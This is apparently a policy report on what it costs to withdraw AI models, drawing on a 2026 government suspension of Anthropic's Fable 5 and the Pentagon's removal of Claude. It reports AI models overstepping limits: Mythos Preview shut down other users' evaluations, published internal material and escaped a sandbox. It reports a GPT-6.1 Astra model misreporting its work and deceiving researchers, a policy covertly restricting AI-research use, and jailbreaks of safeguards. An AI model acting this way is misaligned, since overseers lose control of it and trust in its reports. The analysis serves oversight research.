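The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On 11 September, after the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman warned that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). The Commission's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). That may be enough to act on an obvious danger, but in a disputed case the unit would probably rely heavily on other people's tests.

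EU law is also further along for AI models than for the applications people build on them. The rules for high-risk AI systems in areas such as critical infrastructure and employment will not apply until December 2027, and those for high-risk systems in regulated products will follow in August 2028 (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

Florida sued OpenAI in June, accusing it of misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, and in September asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. In October, eight more states sued OpenAI over harm to users. They want a ban on self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure they are aligned with human values (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026).

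The broadest case began on 12 November, when Public Citizen and three other non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to stop all five from developing or deploying new models. The non-profits argue that the companies are breaking California's unfair business practices law and creating a public nuisance, meaning a harm to public health and enjoyment. Their evidence includes incidents in which models escaped test environments and attacked government websites, and warnings from the companies' own leaders that AI could destroy civilisation.

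The plaintiffs' task is difficult because they need to persuade a judge that developing frontier models is itself unlawful, and the judge would have to decide which research to forbid. Their request concerns new models, so winning would not by itself withdraw any model already in use. But an order against all five companies would not put any one of them at a disadvantage to the others. Florida's proposed order would bind only OpenAI, whose spokesman said that policies should apply to the entire industry. Neither order would bind the Chinese developers behind most of the leading open models.

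A government can often get what it wants without a formal order. OpenAI limited the rollout of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, although Sam Altman said publicly that the process was not "optimal". A few weeks before the June directive, officials asked Anthropic to cut off a telecommunications company's access to Mythos, and a source close to Anthropic said the company quickly complied. Such requests can be faster and more precise than export controls, but they leave the public and the courts much less to examine. One person told Axios that the June directive had created a "de-facto licensing regime", because companies would no longer risk defying the White House.

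### The risk of a wrongful shutdown

The power to act quickly is dangerous when officials are mistaken or act in bad faith. According to CEPA, a foreign policy think tank, the June shutdown came without warning and hurt people who defend computer systems. Rozenshtein warned that barring Anthropic's foreign employees from the models could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Commerce exempted those employees when it partly eased the controls in late June (Tech Policy Press).

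Days before the directive, Dario Amodei had argued in an essay for a government power to block unsafe deployments, provided that it relied on third-party assessments and included protection against political favouritism. Anthropic did not object to such a power, but complained that this order came without a transparent, fair process based on technical facts. It said the letter contained no specific details of the danger and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It also argued that nobody can yet build a model that resists every jailbreak, so a rule that one narrow jailbreak justifies withdrawal would halt almost all new releases. Its own plan was to make broad jailbreaks very hard to find and to use monitoring to catch the rest.

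Officials denied that they were holding everyone to an impossible standard. One told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not exceed the level set by Mythos. David Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product before safety, according to Rozenshtein. Officials also claimed that Anthropic had failed to honour a recent executive order on cybersecurity (Axios).

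By then, many officials no longer trusted the company. Herrera and Nolan, citing *The Washington Post*, report that the government had approved a list of 111 organisations to receive Mythos, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of having ties to China. The National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 launched. This history helps to explain why officials acted so quickly, but it is little help in judging how dangerous Amazon's jailbreak was.

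It also made people suspect that the government was punishing Anthropic for its dispute with the Pentagon. Fortune (2026) reports that Sacks rejected this, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the controls. The later request to OpenAI suggests that the government was worried about more than Anthropic. But OpenAI only had to limit a launch, whereas Anthropic had to shut down a product already in use. Théodore Christakis, a law professor, argues in *The Anthropic episode* that the order may have been a legitimate or a disproportionate response to a security problem, but was not a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe.

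Officials are sometimes right to shut down a model even when the alarm is probably false. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that a reported flaw is serious. A shutdown harms users equally each day whether or not the report is correct, but prevents harm only if it is. The shutdown is therefore worthwhile if a serious flaw would do more than ten times as much harm per day as the shutdown. That is quite possible for a model that could help with major cyberattacks. But if three days of investigation reduce the chance to 1%, the flaw would have to do more than 100 times as much harm per day as the shutdown. This is a good argument for emergency orders that expire after a few days unless officials produce more evidence. The published terms of the June directive include no such deadline.

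A narrower restriction would also do less harm if it turned out to be a mistake. The government could have asked Anthropic to send every cybersecurity request to Opus 4.8 while experts examined the jailbreak, leaving Fable 5 available for other work. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) argues that the United States uses blunt tools because it has no trusted process for evaluating frontier models and no proportionate remedies.

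If officials shut down hosted models too readily, shutdowns could eventually become less effective. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* warns that overly strict controls encourage buyers to switch suppliers and other countries to develop alternatives. Some of those buyers will choose open-weight models, which no one can withdraw when a more serious danger appears.

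## Estimating reversal costs before deciding

Someone who has to decide in an emergency whether to withdraw a model has little time to work out what the withdrawal will cost. An organisation can do most of that work before it adopts or releases the model, while the answer can still change its decision. The expected reversal cost is:

p × (h × T + S + L)

Here p is the chance of needing a reversal, h is the loss per month until the reversal is complete, and T is the reversal time in months. S is the cost of switching to something else, and L is the residue, expressed in money.

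### How to estimate each term

S is the easiest to estimate, because an organisation can rebuild a few workflows on a second model and time the work. It first needs a complete list of its workflows, which many organisations don't have. Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic's AI tools* (2026), published just before the ban, says the Pentagon did not really know how much it used Claude and was reportedly asking its commands. The article also mentions jobs that are easy to leave off a list, such as reconfiguring the data that goes into the model, rechecking how the military shares data with intelligence agencies, and moving to a different cloud. Claude reached classified networks first partly because it was the easiest model to install on Amazon's cloud, which the Pentagon used most.

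An estimate of T depends on what counts as finished. An engineer asked how long a switch will take may count only the swap itself, which Scientific American says takes minutes on a classified network, and leave out retraining the staff. Estimating detection, decision and execution separately helps, because a drill can measure execution time fairly well but gives much less evidence of how long a fault will go unnoticed.

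An office can estimate h by switching the model off for a day and measuring how much less work gets done. This probably understates the loss from a long reversal, because staff can postpone a day's work more easily than a month's. A monthly average can also obscure the moments when losing the model would do the most harm. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said he could not accept the risk that a model would stop working in the middle of a mission.

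The chance of reversal, p, is harder to estimate because a reversal can have several causes. A supplier's planned retirement of a model is almost certain within a few years, but it comes with notice, so h should be small. A government ban is much less likely but more disruptive. It is best to apply the formula to each cause separately and add the results.

Incident statistics are of limited help in estimating p. European financial firms have to report major computing incidents, and nearly 29% of those reported for 2025 involved outside suppliers or other external organisations, according to FOW (2026). This is a share of incidents, so a bank can't use it as the probability that its own supplier will fail. Suppose the firms had 10,000 supplier contracts and 290 such incidents in a year. The rate would be 2.9% per contract, and most of those incidents would probably end with the supplier restoring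 the service, not with the customer leaving.

L is the hardest term to estimate because it includes harm that nobody has discovered yet, some of which may fall on people who have no dealings with the organisation. L also has no obvious upper limit, whereas p cannot be more than 1, which limits how far off a guess about p can be.

The formula also covers only the period from the first sign of a problem, because that is when reversal time begins. Anyone using it to decide whether to adopt a model should add the damage a fault might do before then.

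### An agency with 40 workflows

Suppose a government agency has built 40 workflows on a hosted model. Each would take 3 person-weeks to rebuild on another model, at $5,000 per person-week, so S is $600,000. The agency expects a reversal to take 6 months and to cost it $200,000 a month in lost work. It puts L at $500,000, mostly for finding and correcting past decisions, and p at 20% over the life of its contract. A reversal would therefore cost $1.2 million + $600,000 + $500,000 = $2.3 million, and the expected cost is 20% of that, or $460,000.

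If a tested fallback cut T to 1 month, the expected cost would fall to $260,000. It is therefore worth spending up to $200,000 on the fallback, including maintenance, or about $67,000 a year over a three-year contract.

The table shows what happens if one of the agency's estimates is half the true figure. The fallback still cuts T to 1 month in every row.

| Change | Expected reversal cost | Most the fallback is worth |
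|---|---|---|
| None | $460,000 | $200,000 |
| p is 40% | $920,000 | $400,000 |
| h is $400,000 a month | $700,000 | $400,000 |
| T is 12 months | $700,000 | $440,000 |
| S is $1.2 million | $580,000 | $200,000 |
| L is $1 million | $560,000 | $200,000 |

Mistakes in estimating S and L do not affect the value of this fallback, because the agency would incur both with or without it. The agency can therefore decide whether to buy the fallback without knowing how large the residue might be, but it needs some idea of L to decide whether to use the model at all.

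The terms also depend on one another. The 120 person-weeks of rebuilding would take five engineers about five and a half months. Ten engineers might finish in half the time for the same wages, if they did not get in one another's way and nobody outside had to approve the result. The $1.2 million estimate for lost work may be too high, because the workflows would come back one at a time. If they came back at a steady pace and each mattered equally, the agency would lose half as much.

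In practice, a few workflows usually matter far more than the rest. Suppose 8 of the 40 account for 80% of the monthly loss. Rebuilding those 8 on a second model in advance would cost $120,000. It would save $184,000 on average ($160,000 in lost work and $24,000 in later rebuilding), so it is worth doing. Rebuilding the other 32 in advance would cost $480,000 and save only $136,000 on average.

A fallback also has to survive whatever removed the original model. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) describes an accident in 1961, when an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and one of its nuclear bombs began to detonate. The fall disengaged one of the bomb's four safety mechanisms and the break-up of the aircraft defeated two more, so only the last prevented an explosion. Four mechanisms give much less protection when a single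 accident can disable several of them than when they fail independently. Similarly, a company that bought Fable 5 through both Amazon and Google had no fallback when the June directive removed the model from both.

### Exit plans, funds and bonds

Financial firms, nuclear operators and mining companies already have to plan for the end of an arrangement while it is still working. The rules closest to the agency's problem are in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers banks, insurers and other financial firms.

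Article 28 of DORA, *General principles*, requires firms to keep a register of their contracts for computing services and to have an exit strategy for every service that supports a critical or important function. They must identify alternatives and plan how to move the service and its data to another supplier or in-house. They must also test the plan and review it periodically, and it should let them leave without disrupting their business or worsening service to clients. DORA defines computing services broadly enough that a hosted AI model very probably counts.

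Article 28 does not require firms to say how long an exit would take or what it would cost, so a firm could have a complete plan without knowing its T or S. Compliance is also uneven. The ECB (2026), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, said in March that some were behind on renegotiating supplier contracts and planning for disruption. It promised on-site checks.

DORA's introductory text also recommends that contracts include a mandatory transition period, in which the supplier keeps providing the service while the customer moves. This would help a customer whose supplier was failing or had lost interest in the product. It could be dangerous if the model itself was harmful, because the developer might have to choose between breaking the contract and keeping the model running. An AI contract with a transition period should therefore give priority to the developer's right to restrict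 a dangerous model.

Large banks also write resolution plans, or living wills, which explain how the authorities could wind them up without a public bailout. American regulators can reject a plan and penalise the bank. In 2016 they found the plans of five of the eight largest US banks "not credible", and they later restricted Wells Fargo's expansion until it fixed its plan. This suggests that a first draft often isn't good enough and outside review can expose the gaps. But officials may not use a plan even if it has been approved. When Credit Suisse was failing in March 2023, the Swiss authorities had a resolution plan ready but arranged a takeover by UBS instead, partly because they feared that using the plan would unsettle markets.

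Nuclear operators have to save for decommissioning while a plant is still earning money. In the United States they must regularly report to the regulator how much they have saved. This makes the cost visible decades ahead, but the estimate can still be wrong. Britain's National Audit Office reported in 2022 that the expected cost of decommissioning EDF's British nuclear stations had almost doubled in real terms since 2004–05, to £23.5 billion. Taxpayers had to add more than £5 billion to the decommissioning fund.

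Mining companies usually provide a bond or another financial guarantee before they dig, so that the government can restore the land if they go bankrupt. These guarantees have often been too small. The owner of the Summitville gold mine in Colorado went bankrupt in 1992, and the clean-up cost well over $100 million, many times the bond.

The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, examined the clean-up guarantees for 1,463 mining operations on federal land in 2008. The agency responsible for the land reported that 52 had inadequate guarantees, with a total shortfall of about $28 million, but the auditors put the shortfall at about $61 million. The agency had offset shortfalls at some mines with surpluses at others, although one mine's guarantee cannot pay for another's clean-up. A company could make the same mistake with AI by reporting that its fallbacks can handle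 90% of its work when the one department that cannot stop has no fallback.

Unlike an exit plan, a bond makes the party that creates the risk put up money in advance. An AI developer could similarly set money aside for customers' switching costs, which would give it a reason to keep those costs low. The mining cases suggest that someone other than the developer should set the amount and update it as customers build more on the model.

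### What drug withdrawals show about delay

AI is too new to have good records of how long serious faults go unnoticed, but medicine has such records. Drug withdrawals can therefore serve as a reference class, a group of similar past cases that gives a starting point for a new estimate.

*Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* found that a median of six years passed between the first report of a harmful reaction and the first withdrawal of the drug. For drugs launched after 1960, the median was three years, and a quarter took eight years or more. Regulators did not act any sooner after the first report when that report came soon after launch, which suggests that an organisation has to work separately on detecting harm and on deciding what to do about it.

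The first report of harm can take years. *Post-marketing withdrawal of anti-obesity medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* found a median of 10 years between launch and the first report, although 24% of first reports came within two years. The delay varied with the type of harm: it was 5.5 years for drugs that damaged the heart and 15 years for drugs that people misused. It may vary in a similar way for AI. Amazon's researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards within days, and users noticed GPT-4o's flattery over a weekend, but a gradual loss of skill among staff could go unnoticed for much longer.

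Many withdrawals are also incomplete. *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* examined 95 drugs that regulators or companies withdrew after deaths. Only 26 left the market in every country where they had been sold. Another 16 stayed on sale in some countries after at least two other countries had withdrawn them. The time to the first withdrawal can therefore be much shorter than the time to a complete one.

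These figures have two biases. The studies cover only withdrawn drugs, so they leave out harmful drugs that nobody has caught. They also make delays look shorter for recent drugs, because a drug launched ten years before a study cannot show a 20-year delay in it. This probably explains some of the apparent improvement since 1960.

AI also differs from medicine in ways that should shorten the delay. The developer of a hosted model can search its records for a suspected fault, whereas a doctor may see a rare reaction only once in a career and blame it on the patient's illness. The agency shouldn't enter three years for T just because drugs take that long, but the drug data are a good reason to include some time before anyone acts. If a fault in the agency's model cost $50,000 a month and ran for a year before anyone reacted, it would add $120,000 to the expected cost, an increase of about a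 quarter.

### Checking forecasts against the Pentagon's result

The Pentagon's removal of Claude offers a rare chance to compare forecasts with a result. Defense One published three forecasts the day before the ban. In March, Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) added an estimate for certification from the contractor Joe Saunders. Vincent reported the last forecast, which Michael made when the work was nearly finished.

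| Forecast or order | What it covered | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Three months or longer (February) | Getting an equally powerful tool onto classified networks | Agreements with eight companies after two months; accounts of when Maven moved range from about three months to seven |
| "Before summer" (February) | More frontier models on GenAI.mil, the unclassified portal | ChatGPT and Grok arrived on 31 August |
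| Twelve months or longer (February) | Replacing what Claude could do | Use of Claude ended after about seven months; people disagree about how good the replacements are |
| Six months (ordered on 27 February) | Ending all use | 39 days late |
| 12 to 18 months (March) | Certifying a new system that replaces an existing one | Unknown |
| By the end of September (10 September) | Moving the last 10% | The end of use became public on 5 October |

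The six-month figure came closest, with an overrun of about a fifth. But it was a deadline that people were ordered to meet and worked towards, so it is weak evidence that anyone could have predicted the result. "Three months or longer" is hard to fault because it fits any result of at least three months, including never finishing. Saunders's estimate is hard to judge because much of the actual work may have involved putting a different model into a system that was already certified.

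The only clearly wrong forecast was for GenAI.mil, and it came from an official inside the department. People often underestimate how long their own projects will take, so the agency should probably not rely on its engineers' estimate alone. If the engineers estimated three months for a reversal and it took seven, the expected cost would be $500,000 instead of $340,000.

One case cannot show whether a forecasting method works. Suppose two forecasters each give ranges that they call 90% certain. One is right 90% of the time and the other only 50%, but nobody knows which is which. If one of them gets a single forecast right, the chance that this is the 90% forecaster rises from 50% to only 64%. If the same person gets nine out of ten right, the chance rises to about 98%.

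The Pentagon case is also a test of T alone, because nobody has published reliable figures for h, S or L. It provides almost no evidence about p, since the ban could have happened whether its earlier chance was 5% or 60%. The case became well known because it was so dramatic, so it may not resemble a typical reversal.

Many companies can get better evidence from the model swaps they already carry out. If they wrote down the time and cost they expected for each swap, they could soon learn how far off their estimates tend to be. Customers who lost Fable 5 in June can also check how long they took to recover, which is especially useful because they had no warning.

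### Drills

An organisation that seldom changes models can run drills instead. The cheapest kind is a discussion in which managers work through an imagined emergency. This can reveal that nobody knows who may order a shutdown, but it does not show whether the fallback works. In a supplier-switch test, staff run real tasks on the fallback for a day or a week and compare the results. The most realistic drill switches the model off without warning its users. Netflix has long done something similar with a program called Chaos Monkey, which shuts down some of its servers at random so that engineers learn to build services that keep working when servers fail.

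Eurofi's *Cyber and digital operational resilience* (2026), a summary of a discussion among financial firms and regulators, recommends frequent drills that include senior management and go beyond theory or compliance. This is also good advice for AI, because a drill without senior managers measures how fast engineers carry out an order but not how long managers take to give it. In the Fable 5 episode, the decision took most of the time.

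In the agency's case, a fallback that works is worth $200,000, but an untested one with a 50% chance of working is worth only $100,000. Testing it and fixing whatever is wrong is therefore worth up to another $100,000. But passing a few tests does not prove that a fallback is reliable. After ten successes in a row, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 26%, at the 95% confidence level.

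Developers can run their own shutdown drills, such as withdrawing a model from their staff for an afternoon or practising cutting off one group of customers. A developer that tried to block foreign nationals in a drill would quickly learn that it could not identify them, as Anthropic found when the directive arrived. Drills cost money and can cause real outages, so it makes sense to start with work that can wait.

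No leading AI developer appears to publish an estimate of what reversing a deployment would cost. In 2023, Ee and colleagues found significant gaps in the voluntary commitments that leading developers had made that July, including in monitoring after release and responding to incidents. Developers now publish planned retirement dates for models, and Anthropic's application to list its shares gives investors a fair idea of which computing contracts it could leave. OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss came closest to estimating the harm that would remain after a reversal, but it measured what the model could do and did not estimate what the harm would cost.

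A developer cannot calculate S for its customers because it does not know what they have built. But it could publish how long its last shutdown drill took, how much notice customers would get in different situations, and what share of its business customers had tested a fallback. Nobody publishes these figures voluntarily, perhaps because doing so might seem to advertise a weakness.

### When the residue could be catastrophic

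Multiplying the average monthly cost of a reversal by its average duration can underestimate the total, even when the possible losses are modest. Suppose a mild reversal costs the agency $100,000 a month for 3 months, a severe one costs $300,000 a month for 9 months, and the two are equally likely. The average monthly cost is $200,000 and the average duration is 6 months, which multiply to $1.2 million. But the mild reversal costs $300,000 in total and the severe one $2.7 million, so the true average is $1.5 million. The estimate is too low whenever slower reversals also cost more per month, as they often do, for instance when a ban sends every customer of the same supplier looking for engineers at once.

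The problem is much worse if L could be catastrophic. Suppose that, whenever the agency needs a reversal, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the model has already contributed to a disaster costing $100 billion. This adds 0.2 × 0.0001 × $100 billion = $2 million to the expected cost, more than four times everything else combined. If the chance is one in a million instead, it adds only $20,000. The agency's decision could depend almost entirely on which probability is right, and it could not learn that from drills or records of past swaps.

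Using an average also assumes that gains elsewhere can make up for a large loss. That is reasonable for an insurer with thousands of similar policies, but not for a loss that would bankrupt the organisation or kill many people, because nobody can repeat the decision enough times for the good results to outweigh the bad one.

Alternatively, the decision maker can cap L by setting the largest residue it is willing to risk, ruling out any option that could exceed it, and using the formula only to choose among the rest. The cap works best when it limits what the model can do. If an AI agent can make payments of no more than $20,000 a day in total, and someone checks every payment within ten days, its wrong payments cannot exceed $200,000 before a person sees them. Nobody has to estimate how likely the agent is to fail. Both limits are necessary, because with only a daily limit, losses could keep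 growing until someone noticed the fault.

A cap has drawbacks too. The agency might have to give up a useful system because of a disaster that would never have happened. A cap is also hard to apply to general-purpose models, since almost any of them could conceivably contribute to a catastrophe. A rule that covers every conceivable disaster would forbid nearly all such models, but if it covers only disasters above a certain probability, someone has to estimate that probability, which the cap was supposed to make unnecessary. Limits on payments, access to other systems or actions per hour remove the need for that estimate for some kinds of harm, but they do not stop a model from explaining something dangerous.

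A developer that publishes its weights cannot impose such limits. Before release, it would have to show that the model would stay below the cap even if someone maliciously altered it, including with methods developed after release.

Some of the people who would suffer the residue should help set the cap. Otherwise, a developer might treat a limit on its own legal liability as a cap on L. If a contract limits the developer's liability to one year of fees, and the model causes damage worth a thousand times that amount, customers and the public bear the rest of the loss.

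## Whether staged deployment lowers reversal costs

In a staged deployment, a developer widens access to a model in steps and decides at each step whether to continue, hold or withdraw. This can limit the harm from a mistake by restricting who has the model while people are still learning about it. Staging reduces some reversal costs much more than others, and it helps only if the developer is prepared to act on what it learns.

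### Six stages of access

Developers skip some of these stages and run others at the same time.

| Stage | Who can use the model | What the developer must decide first | What withdrawal involves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's staff | Whether the model could damage the company's systems, or other people's | Cutting off staff and undoing what agents did |
| Outside testers | Government institutes, security firms, researchers | How long they need, and whether they have the version it will release | Ending the tests |
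| Selected partners | Tens or hundreds of vetted organisations | Who gets the model, for what work, and whether they can keep it secure | Moving each partner to a fallback |
| Limited public access | A share of users, or everyone within strict limits | Which problem would stop the expansion, and how many users it takes to find it | Stopping before many people depend on the model |
| General access | Everyone | Whether the safeguards can withstand people who attack them | A shutdown for every customer, whatever they have built |
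| Open weights | Anyone, permanently | Whether the model would be acceptable after hostile retraining | Nobody can do it in full |

A developer can also release a model to everyone but expand its permitted uses in steps. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it sent most biology and chemistry requests to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic later explained that starting with a very broad biology filter let people use the model while the company kept working on the filter. If a narrower filter proves too weak, Anthropic can restore the broad one and leave the rest of the service running.

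### From GPT-2 to written policies

OpenAI made staging well known with its language model GPT-2. In February 2019 it published only the smallest version, with 124 million weights, because it feared that people would use the larger ones for fake news and spam. It published bigger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, in November. By then OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse, and two graduate students had already published their own model of the same size. Nobody could have recalled any of these versions once they were published, so staging delayed the full release without making it reversible.

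Irene Solaiman, who worked on that release, distinguishes six levels of access in her 2023 paper *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*: fully closed, staged, hosted, available through a programming interface, downloadable and fully open. Wider access lets more outsiders study a model but gives the developer less control over it.

Companies have since written some of these decisions into safety frameworks, which explain how they will handle severe risks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared the frameworks of 12 companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the frameworks set conditions under which the company will not deploy a model. Microsoft lists phased release to trusted users among its safeguards. OpenAI's framework covers powerful agents that only its own staff use, and it may require a new assessment if the company publishes a model's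 weights.

Explicit conditions for withdrawing a model already in use are much rarer. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy said that if a model turned out to need stronger safeguards, and the company could provide neither those nor an adequate temporary measure, it would "de-deploy the model" and replace it with a less capable one until the safeguards were ready. Anthropic adopted a new version of the policy in February 2026, so this clause may no longer bind it. Microsoft promises to pause "development and deployment" if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce, and this could cover a model that customers already use. Google DeepMind's promise is weaker. It says that monitoring after release may lead it to revise its safety case, the argument that a model is safe enough. None of the passages that METR quotes on halting deployment sets a deadline for taking a model offline.

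### What staging does to each part of the cost

Staged deployment most clearly reduces the harm that continues while people decide what to do. Suppose a model has 10 million potential users, and a fault harms one user in 100,000 each day. The developer recognises the fault after ten cases and then takes five days to withdraw the model.

| Release | Cases before the developer recognises the fault | Cases during the next five days | Total |
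|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at once | 10, within a few hours | 500 | 510 |
| 1% of users, until the developer is satisfied | 10, after about ten days | 5 | 15 |
| 1% of users for a week, then everyone | Usually 10, soon after the expansion | 500 | 510 |

Staging prevents almost 500 cases in the second row, all of them in the five days after the developer recognises the fault. It also slows detection, because a small group produces fewer cases a day. A developer that expands to everyone after a week will usually have seen about seven cases by then, and has about a 17% chance of having seen ten. Otherwise, it will reach ten only after everyone has the model.

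Staged deployment can still reduce the harm done before detection if the early users report problems more reliably than the public does. If partners reported every case but ordinary users reported only one in ten, a full release would harm about 100 people before the developer received ten reports, compared with ten people in a partner stage. However, the partners in this example would still take ten days to produce ten reports, while the public would take one day. Partners speed up detection only when they look for faults deliberately, as professional testers do.

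The effect of staged deployment on switching costs depends on how much users build during the early stages. The government agency in the earlier example had 40 workflows that would cost $600,000 to rebuild. If it built only five during a trial, leaving would cost $75,000, but if it built all 40, the trial would save nothing. Early partners may build more than ordinary customers do. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that many partners in the company's programme for defending important software were using its Mythos model to write fixes and check software before release. This work is a useful test of the model, but it also makes partners dependent on it.

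Staging also limits the harm that remains after a hosted model is withdrawn, because fewer people will have received harmful answers or let faulty agents act for them. It doesn't help once a model's weights are public, so a developer that plans to publish them has to find problems beforehand. In July 2025, OpenAI postponed its open model to run more safety tests. "This one can't be deprecated," wrote Aidan Clark, a research leader at the company, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). OpenAI published the model, gpt-oss, the next month.

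A slow release also does not reduce what a developer owes for computing power. Anthropic's obligations for the year from October 2026 average about $5.9 billion a month, however many people use its newest model. A developer that needs revenue to pay these bills therefore has a reason to keep its stages short.

### From Mythos to Fable

Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's first Mythos model, had the best-documented staged deployment. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company was worried enough to withhold the model from most staff for a 24-hour review, which it had never done before. Specialists ran about a dozen quick assessments, found no sign that the model was pursuing hidden goals, and recommended going ahead. Staff began using it widely on 24 February.

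Over the following weeks, Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents. When a researcher asked the model to stop one evaluation, it shut down similar ones belonging to all other users. It also posted internal technical material on a public website when an employee had only asked it to prepare the material. In a test, a simulated user told it to escape from a restricted computer. It escaped, then published details of its method online without being asked.

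Anthropic wrote that it had not known how risky the early versions were when it first let staff use them. Its automated tests could not easily imitate the long sessions on networked computers where the trouble occurred. The company changed the model's training several times in response, and nearly all the incidents involved versions earlier than the final one. Internal use therefore revealed a problem that the earlier tests had missed and led to a better model, but the staff who discovered the problem were also harmed by it.

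The model's ability to find and exploit software flaws changed the release decision too. In April, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected partners and not to the public. Its safety framework did not require this restriction. By the company's count there were roughly 50 initial partners, who found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software. (The figure of 12 partners that Herrera and Nolan reported probably covers only the main ones.)

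Anthropic said on 2 June, when it announced about 150 more partners, that neither it nor any other developer that it knew of had built safeguards good enough for a general release. A week later, it launched Fable 5 to everyone. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly the company had moved from restricting such a model to selling one. The two announcements are hard to reconcile, but precision may explain part of the difference. On 2 June Anthropic wanted safeguards that were both strong and precise, but the ones it launched were deliberately imprecise and blocked many harmless requests.

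The partners' experience could not have shown whether Fable 5's safeguards would work. Partners had the model to look for vulnerabilities, which was much of what Fable's classifiers were meant to prevent, and they had little reason to practise bypassing those classifiers. They had also spent two months with an older model, Mythos Preview, while Fable 5 used the newer model that partners received as Mythos 5 on launch day. In April, Willison quoted a plan to try new safeguards first on a less dangerous Opus model. That was a better test of the safeguards, but it couldn't show how hard people would work to get Mythos-level abilities.

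In its launch announcement, Anthropic reported that a bug bounty, which pays people to find flaws, had produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, but that AISI had made progress towards one in a brief first look. Anthropic launched the model despite that progress. Amazon's researchers found their narrower method by the second day, and another person claimed a separate bypass, which Anthropic disputed, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

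Amazon found a narrow jailbreak but no universal one, roughly as the tests had suggested. The testers gave Anthropic little idea of how the government would react to such a finding, and that reaction led to the suspension. A developer can learn about its model during a deployment stage, but it may not learn what officials will tolerate unless it discusses possible results with them beforehand. Anthropic has since promised government testers expanded early access to its safeguards as well as its models.

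General release also exposed a dispute that earlier users had not raised in public. Fable 5 came with a policy that covertly limited its usefulness for AI research. Fortune (2026) reported that AI researchers and developers objected strongly within hours of the launch, and that Anthropic reversed the policy by the next day. The reversal was easy because the company only had to change a rule.

Anthropic repeated the arrangement in September, offering Fable 5.1 to everyone and Mythos 5.1 only to vetted partners, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Partner access now looks more like a separate product than a step towards general release. This gives fewer people access to the least restricted version, but it also prevents partners from serving as early testers for the public version.

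### OpenAI and Google's restricted models

OpenAI's internal tests led to a delay in one case and a cancellation in another. In August 2026, the company said it could not rule out that its upcoming Astra model had "critical" cyber capabilities. It expanded testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI then strengthened its controls and released the model as GPT-6 Astra in September. The tests changed the conditions of the release and probably its date.

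The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, was due in October. OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the model (AFP, *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns*, Digital Journal, 2026). Internal tests had found that the model went beyond what users asked and did not always describe its work accurately. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised task (IANS, *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests*, 2026). Gangwar also reports that the model tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers (*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, 2026).

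This is the clearest case of a stage changing a decision. It also caused customers little disruption, because none of them had built anything on the model. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). If that model replaced the cancelled one, customers waited between 17 and 47 days longer than planned, depending on the planned October launch date. By contrast, OpenAI took about six months to remove GPT-4o, which had been in public use for more than a year.

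Some early testers of GPT-6.2 complained that it got stuck in unproductive loops or stopped before finishing a task. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that OpenAI believes some of them missed its last-minute improvements. That may be a fair defence of the product, but if a developer changes a model after outsiders have tested it, the testers' good results may not apply to the released version either.

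OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners in June at the government's request. Neither OpenAI nor the government appears to have published what the partners found, so it is unclear whether their experience affected the later decision to widen access. Because the restriction came before general release, no ordinary customer lost a working product.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on a widely used index of model performance on 28 October while only selected users could try it, according to Artificial Analysis, which runs the index. Google does not appear to have said what it learned from those users or what would make it widen or end access. Restricted access alone is poor evidence of caution, because a company may also restrict access when it is short of computing power. Anthropic gave capacity as the reason for limiting how long subscribers could use Fable 5 without paying extra.

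### Drugs, software updates and driverless cars

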